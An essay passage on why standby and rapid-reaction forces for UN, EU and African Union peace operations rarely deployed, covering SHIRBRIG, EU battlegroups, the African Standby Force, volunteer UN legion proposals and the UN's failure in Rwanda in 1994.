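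The American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, argued that setting troops aside for this one purpose could cost a great deal for little use. She preferred to speed up the supply of what was hardest to find for an operation, such as headquarters teams, logistics units and hired aircraft. The Americans also doubted whether the chain of command would satisfy PDD-25, their directive of the previous year. Their most practical objection was that the Council might use the force once and then be unable to get it back. If 5,000 soldiers went to stop a massacre, they could not go anywhere else until other troops relieved them, and the UN would again be searching for ordinary contingents. A time limit on each deployment would help only if those replacements arrived.

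On 22 February 1995 the Council replied in a joint statement. It shared Boutros-Ghali's concern, encouraged him to keep studying the options, and declared that the first priority should be "the further enhancement of the existing standby arrangements". Under those arrangements, every government had refused to send troops to Rwanda nine months earlier. The Council asked for a better database, compatible equipment and more participants, none of which would have changed those refusals.

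The Dutch and Canadian governments were already working on more ambitious plans. The Dutch plan, published that April, was for a brigade of individually recruited volunteers. Canada's study, completed in September, proposed a vanguard of up to 5,000 people drawn from national units, with a permanent headquarters to plan for them.

### The Danish-led brigade

Denmark took up the idea of having countries prepare their national units together. In December 1996 it signed a letter of intent with Austria, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden to form the Multinational Stand-by High Readiness Brigade for UN operations, known as SHIRBRIG. Further agreements in 1997 and 1998 created a steering committee of the member governments and a small permanent planning staff based at a barracks north of Copenhagen. The brigade was to have 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers and deploy for no more than six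 months, which addressed the American concern of 1995. It was declared available in January 2000, and membership later grew to more than a dozen states.

The founders expected some members to drop out, so they kept a pool of units larger than the brigade needed. If one government kept its infantry battalion at home, another could send one. This worked as long as members had different reasons for refusing, so it would not have helped in a case like Rwanda. The brigade also promised to be ready within 15 to 30 days of a government's decision to take part, but this did not cover the time governments took to decide.

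The brigade's only real deployment came in its first year. Ethiopia and Eritrea had fought a border war since 1998 and agreed in June 2000 to stop fighting. On 15 September the Council approved a force of 4,200 to monitor the ceasefire. The brigade's Dutch commander, Major General Patrick Cammaert, led the force, and his staff formed the core of its headquarters. A Dutch marine battalion, a Canadian company and a Danish headquarters company began arriving in November, about two months after the vote, and went home the following summer when other UN contingents took over.

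The conditions in 2000 suited the brigade almost perfectly. Both governments had invited the UN, their armies were disciplined enough to keep a ceasefire, and the buffer zone was mostly open country. The Dutch parliament still hesitated, because Bosnian Serb forces had overrun a Dutch UN battalion at Srebrenica in 1995 and murdered thousands of the men and boys sheltering there.

The brigade never again deployed as a fighting formation. Its planners helped set up the headquarters of the UN missions in Liberia in 2003 and Sudan in 2005, but members did not send their battalions. Most members had small armies, which had troops in Afghanistan and from 2007 also had to fill the EU's new standby force. The UN was mostly asking for troops for civil wars in Africa, under Chapter VII mandates that the brigade's founders had not planned for. The members closed the brigade in June 2009.

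### The UN's present system and the review of 2026

In 2015 the UN replaced its old database with the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, in which pledges move up through levels. A government first registers a unit and lists its organisation and equipment. UN staff then visit to inspect the unit, and the two sides negotiate the terms of a deployment. At the highest level, rapid deployment, the government commits to having the unit ready to leave within sixty days of a request. The UN has also offered to pay part of the upkeep of equipment for units at that level.

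The inspections are an improvement, because UN planners in the 1990s often learned what a battalion lacked only when it arrived. But each government still decides after an inspection whether to send its unit. The system has mainly supplied replacements for missions already in the field, and it has had little testing in an emergency, because the UN has not started a large military operation since the one in the Central African Republic in 2014.

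Many states still pledge forces to the UN. At a conference of ministers in Berlin in May 2025, 74 states made specific offers, including 88 military and police units (Chen, in *Reflections on the 2025 Peacekeeping Ministerial*). Since the funding crisis, however, states have offered more units than the UN can afford.

The latest attempt at reform is the Secretary-General's review of all UN peace operations, dated 20 August 2026, which governments requested at a summit two years earlier (United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*). Its main proposals on rapid deployment are modest. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the General Assembly that one paragraph of the review launches a study of the military and police capabilities that operations will need, and that his staff were already assembling the team. The same paragraph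 calls for more flexible ways of finding troops and for more kinds of contributor, according to the United Nations transcript. António Guterres spoke of the need for steady investment in specialised units and for more mobile missions. Neither he nor Lacroix asked governments to keep troops on call, as Boutros-Ghali had in 1995.

Guterres also told the Assembly that peacekeepers should deploy only where there is a peace agreement or at least a robust ceasefire. That rule would remove much of the need for an emergency force, because a ceasefire usually gives planners some warning. It would also have ruled out reinforcing the UN mission in Rwanda in May 1994.

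Governments were polite about the review. Australia looked forward to the study, Germany welcomed it, and India wanted "future readiness" to mean better protection for the soldiers. Chen (2026), a former UN official, is much harsher in *A Start, Not an End*. He reads the review as a defence of existing practice that blames member states for withholding political and financial support, and he points out that it sets no timetable or follow-up procedure. The Institute for Security Studies adds that a new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027 and may drop the project, much as an ambitious 2015 review lost momentum after Ban Ki-moon left. Chen's complaint about the missing timetable is fair, but the review is surely right that reorganising the Secretariat cannot overcome a government's refusal.

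### The EU's battlegroups

The EU had more reason than the UN to expect success, because its members are rich, mostly allied to one another, and used to working together. From January 2007, two battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers each were meant to be on call at any time, with a new pair taking over every six months. One country usually led each group and several others contributed to it. A group was supposed to start operating within ten days of a decision by EU governments and to last thirty days without resupply, or up to 120 with it.

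In the following years EU governments discussed sending a battlegroup several times, and never sent one.

- **Chad, early 2008.** The EU sent 3,700 troops to protect refugees from Darfur. It put the force together country by country over several months, with France supplying about half. A battlegroup of some 2,800 from the Nordic countries, Estonia and Ireland had just gone on call and stayed at home.
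- **Eastern Congo, late 2008.** Rebels were threatening Goma, and the UN asked the EU for a force to hold the line until UN reinforcements arrived. Belgium was in favour. Britain and Germany, which led the two groups then on call, were against it, and the EU sent nothing.
- **Libya, 2011.** EU governments approved a military operation to support humanitarian aid, on condition that the UN's humanitarian office asked for it. The office never did, because aid workers did not want to be seen arriving with soldiers.
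- **Central African Republic, 2013–2014.** A British-led group was on call in late 2013, and Britain opposed using it. The EU recruited a separate force of about 700 instead, which reached full strength in June 2014, six months after French troops had landed on their own.

For most of this period each country paid for the troops it sent, and a common fund covered only a small part of the bill, such as the headquarters. Suppose an operation costs €50 million and the fund pays €10 million of it. A lead nation with 5 per cent of the EU's economy, providing two-thirds of the soldiers, would owe €0.5 million to the fund and €26.7 million for its own contingent. That total is about eleven times the €2.5 million it would owe if all members shared the whole cost by the size of their economies. Because a country on duty when a crisis broke out could face such a bill, some governments avoided duty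 altogether, and in several half-years the EU could not fill both places on the roster.

In March 2022 EU governments agreed on a successor, the Rapid Deployment Capacity, with up to 5,000 troops. It combines larger battlegroups, on call for a year at a time, with aircraft, ships and other units that members identify beforehand. The EU began holding live exercises for it in 2023 and declared it ready in 2025. The common funds now cover more of the cost, including transport. Using the force still requires a unanimous decision, although a state can abstain without blocking the others. The treaty also allows a group of willing members to carry out a mission for the EU if all the members first agree.

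### The African Standby Force

African governments gave the African Union wider powers of intervention than the EU has. Its founding act of 2000 lets it intervene in a member state, without that state's consent, to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A 2002 protocol created a standby force to do so. Each of five regions was to prepare a brigade of up to 5,000 soldiers, police and civilians, who would stay in their home countries until the union called on them. Planners wanted the force to deploy within thirty days for an ordinary peacekeeping mission, to deploy fully within ninety for a more complicated one, and to begin intervening against genocide within fourteen.

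The African Union missed its 2010 target date for its standby force, held a large exercise in South Africa in late 2015, and declared the force ready in January 2016. The regions had progressed very unevenly, and North Africa's brigade existed mainly on paper. The union has never deployed the force as its planners designed it.

Other forces went to Africa's conflicts in place of the African Union's standby force. Uganda sent the first African Union troops to Somalia in 2007, and its neighbours joined later. When armed Islamists advanced through Mali in January 2013, French troops stopped them, because the African force approved by the Security Council a month earlier was not expected until the autumn. Embarrassed, the African Union created a second, supposedly faster standby arrangement, which never deployed either. The countries around Lake Chad formed their own joint force to fight Boko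 Haram.

Regional organisations have sometimes used their part of the standby force, and the results have depended heavily on neighbouring states. In January 2017 troops of the West African bloc ECOWAS, many of them from Senegal, entered the Gambia, and the president, who had refused to step down after losing an election, left within days. In August 2023 ECOWAS ordered its standby force to prepare to reverse a coup in Niger, but Nigeria's senate opposed an invasion, Mali and Burkina Faso promised to fight on Niger's side, and ECOWAS never sent the force. In December 2025 it sent part of the force to Benin after soldiers tried and failed to overthrow the president. In the Gambia and Benin, ECOWAS was helping a government that wanted its troops and a stronger neighbour was ready to lead, whereas in Niger it would have had to fight an army.

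Southern Africa's experience was similar. Its regional bloc approved a force for northern Mozambique in June 2021, nearly four years after an insurgency began there. Rwanda, which is not a member, sent about a thousand soldiers and police under a private arrangement with Mozambique's government, and they arrived before the bloc's force.

African planners regularly complain about a lack of money. In December 2023 the Security Council agreed in principle that UN members' assessed contributions could cover up to 75 per cent of the cost of operations led by the African Union, but it has not yet applied this to any operation. Sierra Leone told the General Assembly in August 2026 that the ECOWAS force needs the UN's help with planning, logistics and training as well as funds. The African Union has also been reviewing the whole design of the African Standby Force to suit it to present-day conflicts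 (International Peace Institute (2025)).

| Arrangement | Size | Stated response time | Years on call | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Standby Arrangements System | Up to 104,000 pledged by 1999 | 60 days | Mid-1990s to 2015 | Some units joined UN missions; none went to Rwanda in 1994 |
| SHIRBRIG | 4,000–5,000 | 15–30 days after each national decision | 2000–2009 | Ethiopia and Eritrea; staff for Liberia and Sudan |
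| UN readiness system, rapid deployment level | Varies with pledges | 60 days | Since 2015 | No new large operation to test it |
| EU battlegroups | Two of about 1,500 | 10 days after an EU decision | From 2007 | None |
| EU Rapid Deployment Capacity | Up to 5,000 | About 10 days for its core battlegroup | Since 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |
| African Standby Force | Five brigades of up to 5,000 | 14, 30 or 90 days, by type of mission | Declared ready 2016 | Never as a continental force; regional parts in the Gambia, Mozambique and Benin |

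### Why the troops stayed at home

The cost rule, which Europeans tend to blame, clearly did harm, but it cannot be the main cause. It gave a government that would have to pay for an operation almost alone a strong reason to vote against it. But the UN reimburses governments for peacekeepers, and the nineteen still refused to go to Rwanda. Britain was spending far larger sums in Afghanistan when it opposed sending battlegroups in 2008 and 2013. The EU has since moved transport and other costs into the common funds, but it still hasn't sent a battlegroup anywhere. Sharing costs would probably help most where a government is willing but poor, which is more often the case in Africa.

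The EU's unanimity rule also explains less than it seems to. It gave every member a veto, but the governments that used their influence against a deployment were usually those whose own soldiers would have gone, and under majority voting they could still have kept their troops at home. The African Union's Peace and Security Council can decide by a two-thirds majority, with no vetoes, yet the African Union's standby force has not done noticeably better. In Rwanda's case, the UN Security Council had already voted to reinforce its mission when the pledging governments refused to send troops.

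The mismatch between the forces and actual crises explains more. A group of 1,500 soldiers who must leave after four months suits an evacuation or a short holding operation, but most of the wars in question needed several times as many people for years. Rotation makes this worse, because the countries on call may have no interest in the place where war breaks out. Suppose twenty countries take turns to lead, two are on call at a time, and five of the twenty would be willing to go to a particular war. The chance that at least one of the five is on call is about 45 per cent, whereas someone organising a coalition can ask all five.

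Africa's regional brigades have a similar problem with geography. Boko Haram's attacks spread across Nigeria, Niger, Cameroon and Chad. These countries had the strongest reasons to fight, but they belong to two different regions of the standby force. The Institute for Security Studies cites their joint force as evidence that being close to a conflict can speed up the response, and criticises the 2026 review for not considering whether neighbours should take part in peace operations. The UN has usually kept neighbours out, which guards against governments with aims of their own, but means asking other countries to take risks for a war that does not affect them.

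Speed has seldom been the obstacle. The UN deployed quickly without needing a standby system at Suez in 1956 and again in 1988, when it put 307 observers on the border between Iran and Iraq within eleven days. The EU battlegroups could probably have met their ten-day target, but in each case EU governments had to agree first and did not.

### Whether unused forces are still worth having

Defenders of these arrangements reply that the training is valuable even if the forces never deploy. Preparing a battlegroup makes several armies use common procedures, and exercises reveal problems such as incompatible radios. The Nordic group gave Sweden, which supplied most of its soldiers, a reason to turn an army built for territorial defence into one that could deploy abroad. The 2015 exercise brought together more than 5,000 people from across Africa, many of whom had never planned an operation with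 their neighbours. Some officers trained for the standby force have since worked in African Union missions.

The battlegroups' benefit to training is real but hard to measure, because the same European armies were also learning to work together in Afghanistan and in NATO exercises during these years. If training is the purpose, a yearly exercise is cheaper than keeping soldiers on call for six months, when they cannot be sent elsewhere.

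SHIRBRIG's planning staff is better evidence for the defenders. Its officers worked together daily for years, and the UN used them in three missions even when the members would not send battalions. A few dozen officers cost little and face fewer risks than infantry, so governments lend them more readily. In 1995 Albright had argued for concentrating on headquarters teams for much the same reasons.

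An unused force can also do harm if governments treat it as a solution. In 1995 the Security Council used the existing standby arrangements as a reason to postpone creating a reserve, although those arrangements had just failed. The EU kept battlegroups ready for eighteen years before it had a replacement for them, and during the crises in Congo and the Central African Republic it could cite a rapid reaction force that its members did not intend to use.

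## Proposals for a UN force of individually recruited volunteers

Standby forces depended on governments to release their soldiers, and governments mostly refused. The UN could avoid this problem by hiring soldiers itself, as it already hires engineers and interpreters. The volunteers would leave their national armies or join from civilian life, sign a contract with the UN and train under UN officers. The Security Council could then send them without a vote by any national cabinet or parliament.

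In *The case for a UN force*, the MIT professors Kaysen and Rathjens point out that Council members "in effect vote twice", once on a resolution and again when they decide whether to supply troops and money for it. Both men expected direct recruitment to make the first vote easier too, because they thought governments would more readily approve a dangerous operation if the casualties were not soldiers they had sent themselves.

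### Lie's guard and Urquhart's volunteers

Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, proposed such a force in a speech at Harvard in the summer of 1948, during the first Arab-Israeli war. He wanted to recruit a small UN guard that the Security Council could use to stop the factional fighting in Jerusalem and support the truce. Johnstone, in *Revitalising UN Collective Security*, puts its planned size at 5,000 and lists supervising truces and protecting plebiscites among its tasks. Lie did not mean it to replace Article 43 forces.

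The Soviet Union thought the plan far too ambitious, and the United States, Britain and France had reservations about giving the UN anything resembling an army. According to Herro (2018), South Africa doubted the UN could afford it, and the Soviet Union argued it might cost more than the UN's annual budget. Lie cut the proposal to 800 guards, but governments rejected that too. In 1949 the General Assembly approved only a small Field Service, whose staff drove vehicles, ran radios and guarded UN property.

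Some private plans were much larger. The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed in 1958 that all states abolish their armies within twelve years and that the UN keep a force of 200,000 to 600,000. In 2020 three scholars revived the idea, proposing a force of 800,000 soldiers at an estimated cost of $150 billion a year.

Brian Urquhart, who had helped run UN peacekeeping for decades, returned to Lie's more modest version in The New York Review of Books in June 1993. He proposed about 5,000 light infantry to fight militias early in a civil war, before the violence spread. The Council would have exclusive authority over the force, and the Secretary-General would direct it from day to day. It would not normally fight the armies of states, and member states would have to support it with aircraft and ships if it got into trouble. Because a fully independent force would take years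 to build, Urquhart suggested starting with volunteers from national armies, who would serve with their governments' permission. The interim force would therefore still have depended partly on governments agreeing to release soldiers.

His article drew replies from a foreign minister, a field marshal, diplomats and a former Nigerian head of state. Most agreed with him about the problem but doubted his solution. Johnstone quotes Urquhart as saying in an interview soon afterwards that he had never thought the idea practical, and had wanted to show that governments would no longer send their armies into dangerous places where they had no national interest.

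### The studies of 1995

Two governments and two groups of researchers produced detailed designs in the mid-1990s. The Dutch foreign minister, Hans van Mierlo, took up Urquhart's idea, and in April 1995 his government published a study of a volunteer brigade of up to 5,000. The brigade would arrive within days of a Council decision and hold on until ordinary peacekeepers came. The Dutch estimated that it would cost about $300 million a year to run, not including the cost of any operation.

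Canada also set out to study a standing UN force, but its officials changed course after consulting governments around the world. Peter Langille, a Canadian researcher who worked on the study, writes in Ku, Sievert and colleagues' *Creating a Rapid Reaction UN Peace Force* (2023) that officials found little or no interest in a standing force among member states. Their report still concluded that volunteers offered the best prospect of a completely reliable force, and recommended studying the idea for the long term. For the near future it proposed the vanguard of national units, which the defence minister described to parliament that September as "a standby force" (openparliament.ca, 1995). Of the Dutch, Canadian and Danish plans of those years, governments carried out only the Danish one, according to Lieverse in *A rapid reaction capability for the United Nations*.

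The most detailed design came from a small American research group, the Project on Defense Alternatives. Conetta and Knight (1995), in *Vital Force*, began with what peace operations had needed between 1988 and 1995 and concluded that the UN should be able to keep 15,000 of its own troops in the field at all times. That required 43,750 people, a larger military than Denmark's or Norway's:

- 22,625 in the combat command, which would have four brigade headquarters, light tanks, artillery and armed helicopters;
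- 15,775 in the support command, for transport, supply, repairs and medical care;
- 5,350 in the general staff, the bases and central support.

A chief of staff would run the legion from UN headquarters. Field commanders would answer to the Secretary-General or to a special representative of the Council. Conetta and Knight also wanted a military advisory council, possibly a revived Military Staff Committee, with full seats for countries that regularly supplied troops.

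Kaysen and Rathjens used this analysis but thought governments would never accept a force of that size. They proposed a legion of 15,000, of whom about 11,000 could deploy, half of them for long periods. It could handle two missions at once. Within six months of each deployment, the Council would review the results and replace the legion with a smaller peacekeeping force, send larger national units, or withdraw. Regional groups of national units would serve as the legion's reserve. Kaysen and Rathjens conceded that, in the American politics of the time, their proposal might look like "sheer fantasy".

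### A service instead of an army

Langille and Urquhart later concluded that the word "force" put off both governments and peace campaigners. They and their allies redesigned the idea as a UN Emergency Peace Service, combining civilian experts, police and soldiers. It would respond to humanitarian, health and environmental emergencies as well as to violence, partly so that it would be busy enough to keep its funding in annual budget negotiations. Langille doubted that governments would pay for a unit they needed only every few years.

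Published estimates of its cost vary. When campaigners presented a book on the service at the UN in 2006, Lee reported in *At the UN, a Commando Unit to Quickly Stop Genocide is Proposed* that it would have 12,000 soldiers ready to deploy within 48 hours and would cost $2 billion to start and $900 million a year after that. Langille's 2023 version has 13,500 people, and he estimates that it would cost about $3.5 billion to start and $1.5 billion a year to run, plus about $1.2 billion a year for field operations. With those operations included, the annual cost would be about three times the 2006 estimate.

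Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two resolutions supporting the service, and Britain's Labour Party adopted it as a peace priority in 2017. Campaigners submitted it to the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* of July 2023, which did not take it up. They then hoped the 2024 Summit of the Future would do so, but the summit instead asked for the review of peace operations that Guterres presented in August 2026.

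Johnstone considers even 5,000 soldiers too many for governments to accept. His civilian protection service would have about 2,400 people in twenty teams, at six to ten bases around the world. Each team would include about fifty civilians, such as mediators and human rights specialists, alongside police, two helicopters and two special forces units of twelve. A team would normally reinforce an existing UN mission by patrolling, negotiating local truces or guarding a threatened site. With only 24 soldiers, a team could protect a village or a camp briefly but could not hold a town against an army.

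| Plan | Size | Main task | Direction | Cost a year, at the time | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie's guard, 1948 | 5,000, later 800 | Guard truces and plebiscites | Secretary-General, for the Council | – | Refused; small Field Service instead |
| Urquhart's force, 1993 | 5,000 | Fight militias early | Secretary-General | $380 million | No government adopted it |
| Dutch brigade, 1995 | Up to 5,000 | Hold on until peacekeepers arrive | UN, under the Council | About $300 million, before operations | Dutch joined the Danish-led brigade |
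| Canadian vanguard, 1995 | Up to 5,000, from national units | Rapid reaction | Permanent UN headquarters | – | Not created |
| *Vital Force*, 1995 | 43,750 | Peacekeeping and peace enforcement | Secretary-General or Council's representative | Under $3.5 billion | Not created |
| Kaysen and Rathjens's legion | 15,000 | Two missions at once | Secretary-General | $1.25–1.5 billion | Not created |
| Emergency Peace Service, 2006 and 2023 | 12,000, later 13,500 | First six months of an emergency | UN operational headquarters | $900 million; later $1.5 billion plus $1.2 billion for operations | Campaign without a state sponsor |
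| Johnstone's protection service | 2,400 | Reinforce existing missions | UN | Not costed | Proposal |

### The price of 5,000 soldiers in the field

Urquhart took his figure of $380 million from a 1992 study, which assumed that governments would sell surplus equipment to the UN below cost. That is $76,000 for each soldier. Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, answered in The New York Review of Books that 5,000 fighting troops would normally need another 15,000 people in support, and that even then rotation would leave up to half of the core force unavailable much of the time. He thought the force could cost well over $1 billion a year.

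The later designs support Evans's point. The force proposed in *Vital Force* needs nearly three people on the payroll, at about $80,000 each, for every soldier in the field. At that ratio, keeping 5,000 soldiers continuously in the field would take about 14,600 people and cost nearly $1.2 billion a year. Kaysen and Rathjens's legion could keep about 5,500 deployed for $1.25 to $1.5 billion. The cost per soldier is similar in all these estimates. Urquhart's total was much lower mainly because he counted 5,000 people in all, which would have put far fewer than 5,000 in the field at any one time.

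Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the same capability would now cost about half of the UN's peacekeeping budget. Supporters reply that the volunteers would replace some ordinary peacekeepers, and that early action is far cheaper than late action. Urquhart cited Somalia, where delay had allowed a larger disaster that then needed a larger operation. This is probably true of some wars, but the UN would have to pay the soldiers every year, while nobody could show how much a prevented war would have cost. A stronger argument is that even the 43,750-strong legion would have cost less than half of one per cent of world defence spending in 1995.

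### Using the brigade once

Even a well-funded force can be in only one place at a time. American officials raised this objection to Boutros-Ghali's reserve of national units in 1995, and it applies equally to volunteers. Lord Carver, a former head of the British armed forces, had already warned Urquhart that other troops would have to relieve a volunteer force as soon as possible. Anthony Parsons, a former British ambassador to the UN, supported the plan but thought 10,000 soldiers would be a more realistic number, because many places would need them at once.

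Suppose the UN has one brigade of 5,000 that spends twelve months in each crisis it answers, and that two crises a year arise at random times. Once the brigade is home, the next crisis comes after six months on average, so an average cycle lasts eighteen months. Three crises arise in an average cycle, and the brigade can answer one of them.

A strict handover after six months shortens the cycle to twelve months, so the brigade is free half the time and can answer one crisis in two. As the table shows, a second brigade helps more than the shorter stay does. The figures are calculated as if the UN sends one brigade to each crisis and leaves the crisis to others if none is free.

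| Share of crises answered | Stay of 12 months | Stay of 9 months | Stay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brigade | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Two brigades | 60% | 69% | 80% |

Soldiers need leave and training, and their vehicles need repairs. If the brigade spent six months recovering after each six-month deployment, it would be unavailable for a year at a time and would respond to only one crisis in three.

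Like the 1995 reserve, the six-month rule also depends on national contingents arriving to replace the volunteers. Langille estimates that the UN needs six to twelve months or more to deploy these contingents, so they would often be late. He expects governments to send them more readily once the volunteers have served through the most dangerous months, but this is plausible only if the volunteers have calmed the violence.

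Oakley, who had been the American envoy to Somalia, proposed that the UN send only one or two battalions at first and make clear that it would leave if the local parties did not cooperate. Urquhart said the idea was valuable and new to him. Leaving would free the soldiers for the next crisis, but the UN would have to abandon people it had promised to protect, and an armed group that knew the departure date could wait for the soldiers to go.

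### Soldiers without a state

Urquhart expected critics to call his volunteers mercenaries, and answered that good leadership, strict selection and dedication to the UN's principles should remove that fear. Parsons pointed to the French Foreign Legion and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who fight well out of loyalty to their units rather than to a nation. But Oakley thought that assembling individuals from many countries would be "militarily unworkable" without the Legion's tough training and shared outlook, which would take the UN many years to develop.

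The French Legion also relies on the French state for military courts, hospitals and pensions. A UN legion would need its own, and Carver listed legal status and discipline among the practical obstacles. Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria's former military ruler, wrote that in some poor countries the entire army would volunteer to escape conditions at home, while some rich countries whose participation mattered most might supply nobody. The UN could set quotas for each region, but that would somewhat weaken the principle of choosing the best applicants.

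A volunteer force would still need aircraft. Conetta and Knight calculated that moving a task force of 1,200 people 5,000 miles would take just under a hundred flights by C-141s, which are large American military transport planes. Eighteen of them could do it in six days. At the same rate, a brigade of 5,000 would need about 400 flights and more than three weeks. Kaysen and Rathjens judged that buying the UN its own transport fleet would be prohibitively expensive, so the legion they proposed would in practice rely on the United States.

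This dependence on the United States would let Washington approve an operation and then decline to transport the troops, a choice that using volunteers was supposed to remove. Kaysen and Rathjens thought Washington would usually help if it had to risk only transport. They were probably right, since governments have lent the UN aircraft far more willingly than infantry. Heavy weapons and air support are harder to count on, because providing them would draw the lender into the fighting.

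### Control by the Council and fear of intervention

Some governments feared an independent UN army, and Urquhart replied that only the Council could deploy it. Kaysen and Rathjens add that every mandate would remain subject to the veto. These limits ought to reassure the permanent members, but they also mean that the volunteers would change little when those members disagreed. Dick Leurdijk, who worked on the Dutch plan, said that the need for a Council decision "just takes us full circle, back to the question of national interests". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, likewise thought that Bosnia had suffered more from a lack of decisions than from a lack of early troops.

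Bozickovic (1993), in *The Urquhart debate*, argued that Security Council control would make the force a danger to weak states outside the Council, because the permanent members would never let it act against themselves and it would fight only in poorer countries. Bozickovic expected small states to each seek the protection of a permanent member's veto, and those without it to become "a kind of international free game". Bozickovic was a former officer of the Yugoslav army, writing while Yugoslavia was breaking up under UN sanctions.

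Some of this was already happening, since governments have long relied on friendly Council members' vetoes. Urquhart's force would also have been too small to conquer a state, and he did not intend it to fight national armies. Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard professor who favoured the plan, suggested recruiting evenly across the world and adding permanent members without a veto to the Council. But a volunteer force would remove the check that countries contributing troops have on the Council. Evans predicted that developing countries would be very reluctant to let the Council act without first assembling the usual mix of national contingents.

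A ready force might also tempt the Council to use it too often. Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, thought governments feared that once the force existed, they would feel compelled to send it to places they preferred to ignore. A supporter would call this an argument for the force, because governments could no longer use a lack of troops as an excuse. The more serious risk, which Johnstone describes, is that an overwhelmed force could draw member states into a war to rescue it. The usual replies are precise mandates and early withdrawal, but both depend on the Council showing a discipline it rarely showed in Bosnia or Somalia.

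### American resistance and Annan's answer

The idea briefly attracted American leaders. In December 1992 former president Ronald Reagan called for a standing UN force, "an army of conscience", that could protect civilians by force. *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* (Serafino 1995) compares this with milder proposals from President Bush and from Bill Clinton as a candidate, who both wanted to train national units for UN service. They saw a special force as a way to share the burden of keeping order. After the deaths in Mogadishu, Clinton's 1994 directive, PDD-25, ruled out a standing UN army.

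The United States then lobbied hard against the Dutch and Canadian ideas, according to *U.N. Rules Out Creation of a Standing Army* (Deen, 1996). Senator Jesse Helms, chair of the Senate's foreign relations committee, accused the UN of trying to create an army under Boutros-Ghali's personal command. A UN spokeswoman answered that the United States could veto any operation and need not send soldiers even to one it had voted for. Her second point was true of ordinary peacekeeping, but it would not have eased Helms's fear of an army that did not need American soldiers.

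In December 1996, shortly before he became Secretary-General, Kofi Annan said he did not think the UN could have a standing army. "The membership is not ready for it," he explained, adding that the idea raised too many financial and legal problems. He hoped rapidly deployable national brigades, such as the Danish-led one, would provide much of the benefit. The United States was the most powerful opponent but not the only one, since Canada had found hardly any support among other governments the year before.

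### Why none of the plans succeeded

Herro attributes the failure of these proposals to objections of principle, practical objections and weak campaigning. The objections of principle come mostly from states that value non-intervention, fear a new form of colonialism or distrust the Security Council as undemocratic. The practical objections are that the force would be expensive, that its soldiers might sit idle and that it would be too small. NATO needed about 50,000 troops to keep the peace in Kosovo, where a small UN force would soon have needed help from national armies.

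Adam Roberts, who published a critical history of the proposals in 2008, doubted in the 1990s whether a comprehensive security system based on the UN was attainable. He has also stressed that crises vary too much for one standing force to be ready for most of them. Kaysen and Rathjens estimate, for example, that watching an agreed truce line takes about a thousand soldiers and that reversing an invasion takes several hundred thousand. A brigade of 5,000 is too big for the first job and much too small for the second. It suits the early stages of a civil war, when a few thousand good troops might still make a difference. Kaysen and Rathjens thought that several thousand volunteers could have protected food aid in Somalia in early 1992. But they warned that, except perhaps in Rwanda, the legion they proposed would have changed little on its own in the crises they studied.

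Herro's argument about campaigning comes from research on the Emergency Peace Service. Its supporters coordinated poorly, came from too few parts of the world and won over no influential government. They also failed to connect the proposal with the killings in Darfur while the public was paying attention. These failings may explain why the UN never seriously considered the service, but they explain less well why earlier proposals failed. Lie proposed his guard as Secretary-General, and the Dutch government had its own diplomats to promote its brigade. Both had access to governments, which understood the proposals and turned them down.

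Herro finds encouragement in the International Criminal Court, which states agreed to create in 1998 after decades of failed attempts. But willing states could set up the court by treaty, and it opened without the United States, Russia or China. A UN force could not bypass those three, because each holds a veto in the Security Council.

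## Whether a ready force could have stopped the Rwandan genocide

Of the crises they studied, Kaysen and Rathjens thought Rwanda the best example of what a standing UN force might have achieved. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists killed at least half a million people there, most of them from the Tutsi minority, although UN peacekeepers were already in the country. A ready force would have made a large difference only if the Security Council had agreed to send it and it could have arrived in time and stopped the killers.

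### The UN force and the genocide

The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mainly Tutsi exiles, had been fighting the Hutu-dominated government since 1990. The two sides signed a peace agreement in August 1993 and asked for a UN force to help carry it out. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the planning visit, estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. The United States had suggested a symbolic 100 and France thought 1,000 was enough, so UN officials doubted that the Security Council would accept 4,500 and asked for 2,548.

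These details come from the independent inquiry the United Nations published in December 1999. Its three members, led by former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, searched the UN's archives and interviewed many of the people involved.

The Council created the force in October 1993 and put Dallaire in command, but dropped a proposal for the force to help recover illegal weapons. The force asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy.

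On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The informant said he had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. He described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium, which had supplied the strongest contingent, would withdraw, and he offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire planned to raid the cache within 36 hours. UN headquarters told him that a raid would exceed his mandate and that he should take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana instead. Headquarters did not tell the Council about the cable.

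On the evening of 6 April, unidentified attackers shot down Habyarimana's aircraft as it approached Kigali. Soldiers and militiamen set up roadblocks within hours, and the next day soldiers murdered the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers sent to protect her. About 1,000 French and Belgian troops flew in to evacuate foreigners, then left. On 11 April, Belgian peacekeepers abandoned a school where some 2,000 people had taken refuge, and the killers waiting outside massacred many of them. Belgium then withdrew its contingent, as the plotters had hoped, and urged the Council to end the whole mission.

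| Date in 1994 | Troops authorised | Troops in Rwanda | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | 2,548 | About 2,500 | Council extends the mission |
| 21 April | About 270 | Falling to about 450 | Council cuts the force |
| 17 May | 5,500 | About 450 | Council votes to enlarge it |
| 19 June | 5,500 | 503 | Secretary-General recommends a French offer to intervene |
| 25 July | 5,500 | 550 | The genocide has ended |

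On 22 June the Council authorised a French-led force, Operation Turquoise, which created a protected zone in the south-west. By 18 July the RPF had conquered the rest of the country, ending the genocide there. The enlarged UN force reached full strength several months later.

### The officers' plan

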